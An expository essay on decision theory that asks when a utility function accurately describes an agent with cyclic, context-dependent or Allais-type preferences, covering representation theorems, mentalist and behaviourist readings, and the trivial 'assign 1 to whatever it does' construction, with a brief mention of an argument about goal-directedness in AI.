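# When Is a Utility Function an Accurate Description of an Agent with Inconsistent Preferences?

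## What a utility function requires of preferences

A utility function assigns numbers to options so that a preferred option always gets the higher number. Economists use utility functions to describe how consumers spend and how investors take risks, and decision theorists use them to work out what an agent with certain beliefs and desires ought to do. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. Many real agents choose in ways that no such assignment can reproduce, because they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or because they rank two options one way in the morning and the other way at night. Whether a utility function can still describe such an agent accurately depends first on the conditions that preferences must meet, which mathematics can state exactly.

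### From a ranking to numbers

The starting point is a preference relation, which records how the agent compares pairs of options. An agent weakly prefers A to B when it prefers A or is indifferent between the two. It strictly prefers A if it weakly prefers A to B but does not weakly prefer B to A, and it is indifferent if it weakly prefers each to the other.

A preference relation is a ranking if it is complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and the same holds for indifference.

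Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and, as transitivity requires, tea to milk. A utility function can then assign 3 to tea, 2 to coffee and 1 to milk. Wolfgang Schwarz points out in the lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that 100, 0 and −8 would be just as correct, because they put the drinks in the same order. More generally, if a function u represents a ranking, so does g(u) for any increasing function g, as *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) notes. Such a utility function is ordinal, which means that it represents only the ranking. The sizes of the differences, 100 between tea and coffee and 8 between coffee and milk, give no information about the drinker.

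In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Daniel Hausman uses a simple example to explain why the two conditions are enough. An agent lists her options on lined paper, with better ones in higher rows and equally good ones in the same row. Every option has a row because her preferences are complete, and no option has to appear in two rows because they are transitive. Any numbering that gives higher rows larger numbers is a utility function. The conditions are also necessary, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, and "larger than" is transitive, so preferences that match the order of some numbers must be complete and transitive. For a finite set of options, then, a utility function exists exactly when the preferences meet both conditions. This is the simplest example of a representation theorem, a proof that preferences meeting certain conditions can be described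 by a utility function.

No utility function can represent preferences that violate transitivity by forming a cycle. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a utility function would need u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A). Together, these inequalities imply the contradiction u(A) > u(A).

With infinitely many options, the two conditions no longer guarantee that a utility function exists. Hausman imagines a buyer who ranks cars by fuel efficiency and uses acceleration only to break ties, where both qualities vary continuously. Her ranking has no gaps and no cycles. But a utility function would have to give each level of efficiency its own interval of the number line, to fit all the cars that differ only in acceleration, and the line cannot contain that many separate intervals. Economists rule out such cases with a further condition, continuity. This condition matters little for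 experimental data, because experimenters record only finitely many choices.

As defined so far, utility represents preferences and need not be a feeling or a good that anyone pursues. When someone takes the banana over the apple, the banana's higher utility means only that she prefers it and is not her reason for taking it.

### Numbers for gambles

An ordinal utility function isn't enough to compare options whose outcomes are uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with two coin tosses. The first leads to an outcome numbered 2 or 4, and the second to one numbered 0 or 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better. But if the numbers are only ordinal, the best outcome can be relabeled from 5 to 10 without changing the ranking of outcomes, and then the second toss looks better, with an average of 5 against 3.

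A cardinal utility function also measures how far apart the options are, because the relative sizes of the differences between its values are meaningful. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to derive such a function from choices between lotteries, which are options that yield various prizes with known probabilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. She is offered either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are adjusted until she is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

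This procedure takes for granted that she values a lottery at the average of its prizes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed which preferences make that assumption true. Their theorem concerns preferences among lotteries, and it has four conditions:

- Completeness, as before, now for any two lotteries.
- Transitivity, likewise.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
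- Independence: the agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a lottery giving A with some probability, and otherwise C, to a lottery giving B with that same probability, and otherwise C. What C is makes no difference.

An agent meets all four if and only if there is a function u such that it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For a lottery L that yields outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formula is

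EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The function is unique except for its scale and zero point, so the only functions that can replace u are those of the form a·u + b, with a positive. For example, the holidays could just as well have the values 1, 4 and 5, using 4u + 1. Temperature scales work the same way. If one day is twice as warm as another in Celsius, it isn't twice as warm in Fahrenheit, but the larger of two rises in temperature is larger on both scales.

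When the number of outcomes is finite, one can construct u directly. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between any other outcome and some gamble between those two, and the outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. By independence, replacing each prize in a lottery with its matching gamble doesn't change the lottery's place in the agent's ranking. Every lottery then reduces to a single overall chance of the best outcome, which is its expected utility. This last step assumes that the agent cares only about overall chances and not about how many stages a gamble has, an assumption that people who enjoy gambling for its own sake violate. Schwarz lists this assumption as a fifth condition, called reduction, while other authors build it into the definition of a lottery.

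The resulting utility numbers describe choices under risk, and one should be cautious about inferring more from them. According to *Expected utility* (2002), Leonard Savage warned in 1954 against confusing this utility function with an older notion of utility in riskless situations, and Kenneth Arrow had already called cardinal utility under certainty meaningless.

The theorem is also conditional. The function exists if preferences meet the conditions, but von Neumann and Morgenstern did not prove that anyone's preferences do. Hausman reports that few economists think even completeness and transitivity are universally true. Some regard the violations as unsystematic noise, and others treat the conditions as a point of comparison. Hausman would be surprised if experimenters could not find intransitive preferences in everybody, given a long and complicated enough series of choices between pairs.

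### How preferences break the requirements

Cycles are the plainest failure. Schwarz describes a traveller who would choose Rome over the mountains, because the mountains frighten him, home over Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and the mountains over home, because staying at home would be cowardly. Transitivity fails. Each choice has an intelligible reason, but a different reason decides each pair. (Cycles may also be expensive: Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, starts from the case of an agent who pays to trade back to where it began.)

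Gaps in an agent's ranking violate completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as doubtful that an agent should be able to compare two more people in the world learning to read with two more people living to sixty. A small bonus can often distinguish a gap from indifference. Someone indifferent between two jobs will take whichever comes with an extra ten pounds, whereas someone who cannot compare the jobs may still be unable to compare them with the bonus added. A single utility function cannot represent a gap, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Representing one takes a set of functions, with the agent preferring A to B only when every function in the set ranks A higher. Many decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in thinking gaps are harmless as long as the agent could fill them without violating transitivity or any other requirement of rationality.

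A single utility function gives each option one number for all occasions, so the agent's ranking must also stay the same from one occasion to the next. The formal conditions do not include this requirement, and an agent can meet them at every moment while its ranking changes between occasions. Hausman lists the further assumptions that economists usually leave implicit: preferences are stable over time, do not depend on context or framing, and are not affected by the presence of other options. He calls independence of context "scarcely tenable even as an extreme idealization".

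An agent's preferences can depend on which options are available. In an example from Schwarz, Amartya picks the medium slice of cake when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but picks the small slice when offered only the small and the medium. A utility function over slices would have to rank medium above small and small above medium. His choices violate what Benavoli and Azzimonti call the Chernoff condition, which requires that an option chosen from a set also be chosen from any subset that contains it. Economists often call a condition of this sort "independence of irrelevant alternatives". Some textbooks also use that name for von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence, a different condition that concerns lotteries.

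Wording can change a person's choice, just as the menu can. Suppose a patient agrees to an operation when the surgeon says that 90 percent of patients survive it, but refuses when the surgeon says that 10 percent die. This violates independence of framing, because the operation and its odds are the same in both cases. A utility function over treatments gives the operation a single number, which cannot be both above and below the number for no treatment.

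The context also includes the agent's bodily state. A sober drinker prefers having one drink this evening to having none or two, but after the first drink he prefers a second. His ranking of one drink against two depends on how much alcohol is in his blood, so independence of context fails again. Ownership can have a similar effect. In another of Schwarz's cases, Emily finds a red mug and a blue one equally desirable, buys the red one, and then turns down an offer of a pound to swap. If the mugs still had equal utility, she should have accepted the offer.

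In a reversal over time, a person's preference between the same two options changes only because time has passed. For example, someone asked in January prefers 110 pounds on 2 June to 100 pounds on 1 June, since one more day hardly matters at that distance. When 1 June arrives, she takes the 100 pounds. Her ranking may be complete and transitive on both days, but it is not stable between them.

All these verdicts depend on how one describes the options. If "the medium slice when it is the largest on the plate" and "the medium slice when a larger one is there" count as different options, Amartya's choices are consistent. Here, preferences are inconsistent when no single utility function over the options *as described* reproduces them.

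The choices that Maurice Allais published in 1953 are of another kind. Allais was the most prominent critic of expected utility, in the judgment of *Expected utility*, and his example attacks independence alone. In its usual textbook form, people first choose between

- one million dollars for certain, and
- an 89 percent chance of one million, a 10 percent chance of five million and a 1 percent chance of nothing.

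Then they choose between

- an 11 percent chance of one million, otherwise nothing, and
- a 10 percent chance of five million, otherwise nothing.

Many people choose the certain million in the first pair and the chance of five million in the second. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first choice requires u(1m) > 0.89·u(1m) + 0.10·u(5m), which simplifies to 0.11·u(1m) > 0.10·u(5m). The second choice requires the reverse, 0.10·u(5m) > 0.11·u(1m), so no utility function satisfies both inequalities.

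Both options in the first pair include an 89 percent chance of a million, and the second pair differs only in that this 89 percent yields nothing. Independence requires that this shared part not affect the choice, but for these people it does. They can still rank all four gambles completely and without cycles, for example with the certain million first, then the alternative to it, then the chance of five million, then the chance of one million. The numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, so these people can have an ordinal utility function over the gambles, but not an expected-utility function. It is still disputed whether people who choose this way are making a mistake, and Hausman thinks that some violations of independence at least appear rational.

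### Existence, fit and use

Whether a utility function accurately describes an inconsistent agent is really several questions. One is whether any function reproduces all of the agent's preferences. For a given set of preferences and a given description of the options, the answer is yes or no, and a single cycle is enough to make it no. This test therefore doesn't distinguish an agent with one cycle among a thousand options from an agent that decides everything by tossing a coin, since both fail.

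We can measure how closely the best utility function fits, for instance by counting the choices it contradicts. The ranking "Rome, mountains, home" contradicts only one of the traveller's three choices, and no ranking does better. So no utility function represents his preferences, but the best one still reproduces two thirds of them.

Whether a utility function is useful depends on its purpose, and neither its existence nor its fit is enough to settle the question. If a customer has been observed only once, choosing tea over coffee, a function can fit that record perfectly and still be no help in predicting whether she would like milk. A café owner who ranks a regular's drinks correctly nine times in ten can use that ranking to decide what to stock. A doctor's ranking of a patient's wishes that is wrong only about the operation fits more closely, but it is a worse guide if the doctor needs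 it to decide whether to operate.

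## What the function is supposed to describe: a mind, a record of choices or a pattern

Suppose a utility function assigns 3 to a man's morning coffee and 2 to his morning tea. On the mentalist reading, these numbers describe a mental state, a preference for coffee that helps cause his choices. On the behavioural reading, they only summarise what he chooses. Interpretivists hold that he really has preferences, but that having them consists in behaving in ways that make sense under the right kind of description. If the man likes coffee better but drinks tea out of habit, a function that ranks coffee higher is accurate on the mentalist reading but not on the behavioural one.

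### Preferences as states of mind

Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, observes that philosophers usually adopt the mentalist reading and economists the behavioural one. In Hausman's version of the mentalist reading, a preference is a "total comparative evaluation", meaning that someone prefers A to B if she judges A better, taking into account everything she considers relevant. A preference of this kind can explain a choice. "She took the coffee because she prefers it" gives a cause and a reason, but if preferring coffee just means choosing it, the sentence only repeats that she took it.

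Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend mentalism by comparing preferences with electrons. Physicists can't observe electrons directly, only the trails they leave in a cloud chamber, but they accept that electrons exist because their best theories could not be true otherwise. The best economic theories of choice all contain something that plays the role of preferences and beliefs. By the same standard, anyone who accepts those theories should provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs are real. Dietrich and List add that preferences motivate an agent's actions, so whatever plays their role has at least one mark of a mental state. This is their answer to the possible objection that it could be real without being mental.

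Their main opponents are Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, two economists who published "The Case for Mindless Economics" in 2008. As Dietrich and List present them, Gul and Pesendorfer hold that only choices are evidence for an economic theory, that two theories with the same implications for choice are equivalent, and that a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of some function. Dietrich and List make four charges against this position:

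- It fixes the evidence in advance. Better microscopes enlarged what biologists could observe, and economists may likewise learn to use verbal reports or physiological data.
- It confuses the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived.
- It treats what nobody can observe as if it did not exist, which is a plain mistake in logic.
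- It makes a dogma of maximisation. Whether people maximise one function is an empirical question, and there are rival theories, such as Herbert Simon's view that people settle for an option that is good enough.

The last objection also limits what the comparison with electrons can establish. If the best theory of an inconsistent agent does not assign it a single utility function, the comparison gives no reason to believe that the agent has one in its head. It supports believing in whatever preference-like states the theory does contain, which might be several drives or a set of social rules.

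For a mentalist, an accurate utility function must do more than match the agent's choices. Dietrich and List discuss a dinner guest, invented by Amartya Sen, who never takes the largest apple, just as Amartya never took the largest slice of cake. He may have preferences about apples in particular company, or he may want the biggest apple but obey a rule of politeness. Both hypotheses imply the same choices at this table, but they attribute different thoughts to him and may predict different choices elsewhere, for example when he is alone. Dietrich and List borrow a distinction from the decision theorist Peter Wakker between models that only reproduce behaviour and models whose inner workings also match the agent's, which are the kind a mentalist wants.

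A utility function can contradict some of an agent's choices and still describe her mind accurately. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that many people will drive across town to pay $40 for groceries instead of $50, but not to pay $2,285 for a computer instead of $2,295, though both trips save ten dollars. They reject the defence that such a shopper still maximises utility because she takes a special pleasure in large percentage discounts. If utility includes every impulse, bias and habit, they argue, it is only what remains of preference once belief is factored out, and it becomes trivial that people maximise it. Psychologists instead explain the odd choice by something that interfered with her pursuit of what she wants. On that account, a function that values ten dollars equally in both shops may describe her desires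 correctly, even though her choice about the computer departs from them.

### Preferences as a record of choices

For a behaviourist about preference, there can be no such gap between preference and choice. To prefer A to B is, roughly, to choose A over B, or to be disposed to choose it if both were on offer. Paul Samuelson helped establish this approach in economics from the 1930s as revealed preference theory. *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma 2021) defends it without denying that minds exist or that desires cause actions, so the defence differs from the older psychology that refused to mention minds.

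Thoma points out that people choose from habit, on impulse, out of duty and after careful calculation, and that psychologists agree people choose in different ways in different circumstances. Economists have also applied decision theory with some success to rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. If a model fits what all these agents do, Thoma thinks it sensible to leave the causes unspecified. A theory of consistent choice then applies to every consistent chooser, whatever produces the consistency, whereas it would apply to fewer agents if a mentalist tied it to one kind of mental process.

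Mentalists reply that the loss is worth it, because only their reading lets us explain choices by desires, as we do in everyday life. Thoma objects that the preferences in decision theory are about the wrong things to serve as everyday desires. In her example, her flatmate sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next, although both were available each day. He has an easy explanation, which is that she prefers the taste of coffee but had an important meeting on the second day and wanted to stay calm. These desires are for simple things, the taste of coffee and calm nerves.

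The flatmate might now build a decision-theoretic model of her choices. If the only options are "coffee" and "tea", she has ranked them in opposite ways on successive days. He can't call her indifferent, because on each day she would have looked for the drink she wanted if he had mislaid it. To get a consistent ranking, he has to add more detail to the options: the caffeine, the meeting, how much milk is left and whether she is late. In the resulting model, she prefers tea to coffee on a day when she has an important meeting, there is enough milk, and so on, though she may never have formed an attitude to options that specific.

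Even if she had, it would explain little. Thoma imagines a child who swaps one card for another and, when adults ask why, answers that she preferred it. They would take this as mockery, since they wanted to know what she liked about the card, such as whether it was prettier, completed a set or gave her an advantage in a later game. Replacing "it" with a full description of the card and the situation doesn't help, because nobody could tell which features she chose it for and which she put up with. An observer can find that out only from a pattern across many swaps, and the pattern is there whether or not we think each detailed preference is a state of the child's mind.

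One objection is that an agent could hardly be so consistent across many circumstances without weighing them all against one another, which would give her the sort of detailed attitude that Thoma doubts. Thoma replies that other mechanisms could produce consistency. Agents whose choices conflict risk losing money or worse, so people may have learned to repeat only consistent choices, and evolution may have given animals unconscious ways of avoiding conflicts. Her reply establishes that consistent choice is possible without total evaluations, but not how common that is. Hausman's description may still be right for people who deliberate at length.

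What is left of accuracy on the behavioural reading is agreement with choices, including choices that the agent would make but has not yet made. Even so, a behaviourist cannot ignore the mind completely. Thoma concedes that the model must describe the options in a way that fits what the agent believes about them, because someone who thinks that the coffee is decaffeinated is not choosing what an outsider sees her choose. As with Amartya's cake, accuracy also depends on how one describes the options: a function over "coffee" and "tea" gets one of the two mornings wrong, while the longer descriptions let a function get both right. (How much such redescription can achieve, and what it costs, is the subject of the next section.)

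Okasha argues that the mentalist reading is preferable for describing agents, while the behavioural reading is indispensable for advising them. On the behavioural reading, any agent with suitably consistent preferences already maximises the function that represents them, so telling her to maximise expected utility amounts to telling her to keep her preferences consistent. Whether a function accurately describes an inconsistent agent is a descriptive question, and Okasha and Thoma take opposite views on which reading to use for such questions.

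Mentalists and behaviourists may disagree less than they seem to. In *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, Clarke (2020) denies that there is a clear line between them. He criticises mentalists like Dietrich and List, who identify mental states by the role they play. If a preference is whatever leads an agent to make a certain choice in a certain situation, then when we attribute a preference to her we are describing how she would respond to various situations, and behaviourists describe the same thing. Clarke argues that these mentalists can keep their view distinct from behaviourism only by restricting what counts as a cognitive variable in ways they would not welcome. They also risk being wrong about how easily an agent's dispositions to choose can change, a question on which behaviourists need not take a position.

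### Reading attitudes off behaviour

David Lewis and Donald Davidson tried to infer real states of mind from behaviour. They asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a stranger, but nothing about her thoughts or language, could work out what she believes and desires. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, name the stranger Karla. The interpreter may use principles implicit in everyday psychology, above all a principle of charity, by which he tries to make good sense of her. But three charitable people with different beliefs and desires of their own would probably interpret Karla differently.

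Representation theorems seemed to remove that freedom. Lewis and Davidson admired a theorem that Ethan Bolker proved for Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory: if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, one can deduce from them a probability function and a utility function. So the interpreter watches what Karla chooses, assigns her preferences that meet the conditions, and calculates her beliefs and desires. Lewis and Davidson also made the philosophical claim that decision theory spells out what it is to have beliefs and desires. If so, the interpreter can't go wrong at this step, because for Karla to want tea is just for her to fit a description on which she wants it.

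According to Meacham and Weisberg, without the added claim the theorems show only that one *can* represent an agent as maximising expected utility, just as one can represent a cash machine as a hard-working bank teller. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes, until now a perfect maximiser, receives a blow to the head that gives him all the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but doesn't change his preferences, understood as dispositions to act. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and believes that a certain plan would do it, but he goes on protecting her. The theorem still assigns him his old utility function, which fits everything he does but misdescribes what he wants, the reverse of the shopper's case.

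Lewis could answer that no mind like the injured Holmes's is possible. Meacham and Weisberg then ask what kind of claim connects the theorem's functions with actual desires. If the claim is that real people satisfy the theorem's conditions and have the desires it assigns, experiments refute it, since people reliably violate independence and often transitivity. If the claim is only about what our desires would be if our preferences satisfied the conditions, we have no evidence for or against it, because nobody has encountered such agents. Defining "utility" as whatever the theorem assigns would leave agents who violate the conditions with no utilities, and the word would no longer cover the desires we wanted to understand.

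The proposal that matters most for inconsistent agents is that people's preferences *approximately* meet the conditions, and that the functions that fit nearby consistent preferences approximate their real beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg object that this is trivially true if "approximately" is loose enough. They think that to be interesting, it would have to describe people better than any other theory at the same level of abstraction, and that it does not, because theories such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory predict choices between gambles more accurately. These two complaints are often run together, but I would separate them. Stating the margin of error as a number answers the first. The second still applies, at least to anyone who claims that the approximate function is the best available account of the agent's mind.

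Hattiangadi and Stefánsson raise a related trilemma for interpretivists who rely on the existing theorems. Either the method leaves the correct interpretation of Karla undetermined, or it does not apply to ordinary agents, or it needs information that an interpreter who starts from physical facts cannot have. The third problem arises because a preference for tea over coffee is already a state of mind with a content, so an interpreter who begins with Karla's preferences assumes some of what he was supposed to deduce. Lewis suggested only that one might read preferences off "raw behaviour". The theorems also do not apply to an agent with cyclical preferences, so on a strict version of interpretivism there would be no fact about what she wants.

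### One set of choices, several minds

Lyle Zynda showed in 2000 that even consistent preferences fit more than one pair of beliefs and values. Suppose Karla thinks there is a 0.7 chance of a dry day and a 0.3 chance of rain. A picnic has utility 10 for her if it is dry and 0 if it rains, and the museum has utility 6 in any weather. The picnic's expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 and the museum's is 6, so she chooses the picnic.

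Zynda's alternative replaces each probability p with 9p + 1. Karla's degree of belief in a dry day becomes 7.3 and her degree of belief in rain 3.7. These are not probabilities on any scale, since they add up to 11 while certainty is 10. To compensate, the rule for combining beliefs with utilities changes too. For each kind of weather, it still multiplies the degree of belief by the utility, but then subtracts the utility before adding the results. The picnic scores (7.3 × 10 − 10) + (3.7 × 0 − 0) = 63, and the museum scores (7.3 × 6 − 6) + (3.7 × 6 − 6) = 54. Every option's score is nine times its old score, so the ranking never changes.

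Another alternative keeps the ordinary rule and ordinary probabilities but moves part of the belief into the values. Karla could think that dry weather and rain are equally likely but enjoy everything more when it is dry. Her utilities would then be the original ones multiplied by 0.7/0.5 for dry weather and 0.3/0.5 for rain. The picnic is now worth 14 on a dry day, and the museum is worth 8.4 on a dry day and 3.6 on a wet one. With even odds, the expected utilities are again 7 for the picnic and 6 for the museum.

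| Description of Karla | Belief in dry weather | Belief in rain | Picnic | Museum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expected utility | 0.7 | 0.3 | 7 | 6 |
| Zynda's alternative | 7.3 | 3.7 | 63 | 54 |
| Utilities that depend on the weather | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7 | 6 |

For a behaviourist, the three rows are three ways of writing down the same thing. Zynda wanted beliefs to be real to some extent, and he suggested that only what all such descriptions have in common is real. He concluded that degrees of belief are purely ordinal. On this view, Karla thinks dry weather more likely than rain, but there is no fact about how much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much. People can stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien without any thought, but they need a moment to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. How long people deliberate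 seems to depend on how far apart their degrees of belief are, and an ordering doesn't include those distances.

In *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott offers a way to keep treating the distances between utilities as real. One can measure length so that the lengths of two parts add up to the length of the whole, or on a converted scale where they multiply to give it. Switching scales changes how the laws of physics are written, but it doesn't change the rods or show that only the order of their lengths is real. Elliott likewise treats Zynda's alternative as the ordinary description in another format. The weather-dependent description differs in more than format, because a change of format turns each old number into one new number, and here the museum's 6 has become 8.4 in one place and 3.6 in another. So the first two rows of the table describe one possible mind and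 the third describes a different one.

That shows when two descriptions disagree, but not which one is true of Karla. We cannot find out from her choices between the picnic and the museum, so a mentalist has to look for other evidence, for instance by asking her how likely she thinks rain is. The behaviourist makes a more modest claim that is easier to check. All three rows put the picnic above the museum, so a function over the two outings that does the same is accurate about her choice, whatever mental state produced it.

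### Patterns and brains

Daniel Dennett's essay "Real Patterns" (1991) offers a way to treat a utility function as describing something real without deciding what produces the agent's choices. He proposed that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list of them, even if that description gets some items wrong.

If someone has chosen once between every two of 20 drinks, a complete list of her choices takes 190 bits, one for each pair. A ranking of the drinks takes about 61 bits. If ten of her choices contradict the ranking, listing those exceptions takes about 54 more, for a total of roughly 115. Her choices contain cycles, so no utility function represents them, but the ranking is still a real pattern by Dennett's standard because it shortens the description. If she had tossed a coin for each pair, the list of exceptions would on average be too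 long for a ranking to shorten the description.

On this reading, accuracy comes in degrees, which suits inconsistent agents better than the strict interpretivism of the theorems. The reading also allows more than one real pattern in the same choices. A short ranking with ten exceptions and a longer model of several drives with two exceptions can both be shorter than a complete list of the choices, and which to use depends on how much error one will accept for brevity. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson take Dennett to be less of a realist than Lewis, because in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he says we project beliefs and desires onto what is fundamentally a physical system. Someone who wants to know what Karla *really* wants may therefore find his answer insufficient.

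At the other extreme, the most literal version of mentalism claims that the brain computes a value for each option and selects the option with the highest value. Neuroscientists disagree about this. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported neurons in monkeys whose firing varied with the value of the juices on offer, and in 2021 Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued against the idea that the brain stores such values. Even if some neurons do encode value, that would not be enough to establish a single utility function, because their signal would also have to stay the same when the animal's thirst or the other juices on offer changed.

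Psychological models of choice offer little support for the literal version. In decision field theory, which Thoma cites, a person considers one aspect of an option at a time, such as its price, taste or calories. Her attention shifts between aspects at random, each evaluation adds to the running result, and she decides when the result reaches a threshold. She may choose before considering every aspect, without ever forming a total evaluation. Thoma also says there is fairly solid evidence that when experimenters ask people for preferences about anything but very simple outcomes, people typically construct their answers on the spot.

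Dietrich and List would not want mentalism to depend on what happens in single neurons. They argue that everything in the mind may depend on the brain without the brain being the best level at which to explain behaviour. When a cat appears in the kitchen as its owner prepares food, it is simpler to suppose that the cat wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen than to trace the nerve signals from its nose to its legs. This explanation is also easy to adjust. If the smell of food comes from the living room instead, we can expect the cat to go there. Dietrich and List accept brain data as evidence that may help decide between rival accounts of an agent's preferences, but they locate the preferences at the level of the mind. If Hayden and Niv are right, the literal version fails, but a preference in Dietrich and List's sense could still be real, provided that something in the agent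 plays its role.

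## Why some utility function can be found for almost any behaviour

A utility function that ranks the picnic above the museum is informative about Karla because she could have proved it wrong by choosing the museum. If an observer picks the function after seeing what she does, and describes the options as finely as he likes, he can always find one that fits, so nothing she does could prove him wrong.

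### One for what the agent does, nothing for the rest

The simplest recipe takes one line. Let h be everything that has happened up to some moment, and let a be an action open to the agent at that moment. Then set

u(h, a) = 1 if the agent does a after h, and 0 otherwise.

A utility function can assign 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else, so that the agent always takes the action with the highest utility. If a man walks to the station on Monday, turns back halfway on Tuesday and spends Wednesday morning hopping on the spot, the function for Wednesday assigns 1 to hopping and 0 to catching the train. Grace (2021) gives the example of a creature that only twitches on the ground, which maximises a function that returns 1 for whatever it does.

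The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this construction in 2018 to argue against an inference about advanced AI. According to *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, he argued that we can't infer that a system has goals from the fact that it maximises some utility function, because every behaviour maximises some utility function but not every behaviour aims at a goal. Shah allowed the observer to know what the agent would do after every possible history, including histories that never happen. The construction still works, because the function copies that knowledge. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions don't rule it out either, because most of them concern lotteries and the agent here hasn't been asked to choose between lotteries.

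Those who think such a function is useful point out that it need be only slightly longer than a computer model of the agent. Given any such model, one can add a few lines that run it, assign 1 to the action it produces and 0 to the others, and then select the action with the highest value. This also puts a person, a company and a machine into a common format, so that one can compare them and apply general theorems to all three.

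Critics answer that the added lines are useless. One has to know what the agent will do before assigning the numbers, so the numbers can't help predict it, and they play no part in how the agent decides. Critics also complain that if every sequence of actions maximises something, no action is irrational and utility theory has no content. The defenders reply that nobody calls a universal computer useless just because it can be programmed to predict anything.

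The comparison to a programming language is fair, but it helps the critics more. A programming language is useful for writing down theories of the weather, but knowing that a computer can simulate the weather doesn't give us a forecast. Similarly, saying that an agent maximises some utility function doesn't predict its behaviour if any function is allowed. An economist can't predict how a customer will respond to a higher price from a function that only assigns 1 to each of her past purchases. He has to restrict which functions he will accept, for example to those that assign higher utility to more money.

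### States or histories

One proposed restriction concerns what utilities are assigned to. Suppose a hungry woman eats a good meal until she is full, and would then happily pay a small fee to be hungry again so that she could enjoy another. If utilities are assigned to states, meaning the condition of the world at one moment, her choices are contradictory, because she prefers being full to being hungry when she eats and the reverse when she pays. She looks like the agent in a money pump who pays to get back to where it started. If utilities are assigned to whole histories, her choices are consistent, because she prefers an evening with two good meals to an evening with one, and the fee lets her enjoy the second.

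Many ordinary values are most naturally represented by a utility function over histories. Whether someone keeps a promise, for example, depends on what she said last week, which the present state of the world may not show. But a utility function can rank histories in any order. Someone might trade an apple for a banana, the banana for a cherry and the cherry for the apple, paying a penny each time and never eating any fruit. She may rank the history in which she does this above all others.

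Defenders of the money-pump argument therefore propose to count only utility functions over states, where states contain no record of the agent's actions. The trivial construction then fails because it needs to refer to actions. Their opponents ask why an agent's preferences should be about states at all, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to any set of outcomes and gives no reason to choose one set over another. Evolution may provide a reason. An animal that spent its energy going round in circles would leave few descendants, so evolution should favour animals that care about where they end up. But this is evidence about how agents come to exist, and it can be stronger for some agents than for others.

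A compromise is to give each moment a value and add the values up. The total still depends on the whole history, but no longer in an arbitrary way. If a moment's value may depend on the action as well as the state, one can give 1 to each action the agent takes, which is the trivial construction again. If it may depend only on the state, the utility function cannot account for promises unless the state includes a record of them, and then someone has to decide what else the state should record.

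Another suggestion is that preferring B to A means dropping A in favour of B when B comes to mind during deliberation. An agent with cyclic preferences would then deliberate forever, dropping A for B, B for C and C for A. The woman with the two meals does not deliberate forever, because she has a plan and carries it out. This definition explains why a cycle would be bad for an agent even if nobody offers it trades. But it takes the evidence for a preference from how the agent thinks instead of what it does, which a behaviourist about preference will not accept.

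### What a consistent ranking rules out

Counting shows how much we give up by allowing an unrestricted choice of description. Suppose someone must choose one option from every possible pair in a set of ten. There are 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs with two possible answers each, so there are 2⁴⁵ possible patterns of answers, about 35 trillion. Each transitive pattern corresponds to exactly one ranking of the ten options, and there are 10! = 3,628,800 rankings, so only about one pattern in ten million is transitive.

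| Options | Pairs | Possible patterns | Transitive patterns | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 12% |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 10 million |

Someone who tosses a coin to choose between each pair of options will look consistent three times out of four when there are three options, but almost never when there are ten. A ranking also allows predictions. If someone chooses consistently among ten options, the nine answers that compare each option with the next one down in her ranking determine the other 36.

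The description of each option can also include the pair on offer, so that "tea when the alternative is coffee" and "tea when the alternative is milk" are different options. This gives 90 options, each of which occurs in only one pair. Transitivity needs an option that occurs in two pairs, so it never applies. All 35 trillion patterns pass the test, and the first 44 answers don't help predict the 45th. The experimenter could still learn something by repeating a question, since she would expect the same answer. If the description also includes the date, she no longer has a reason to expect that.

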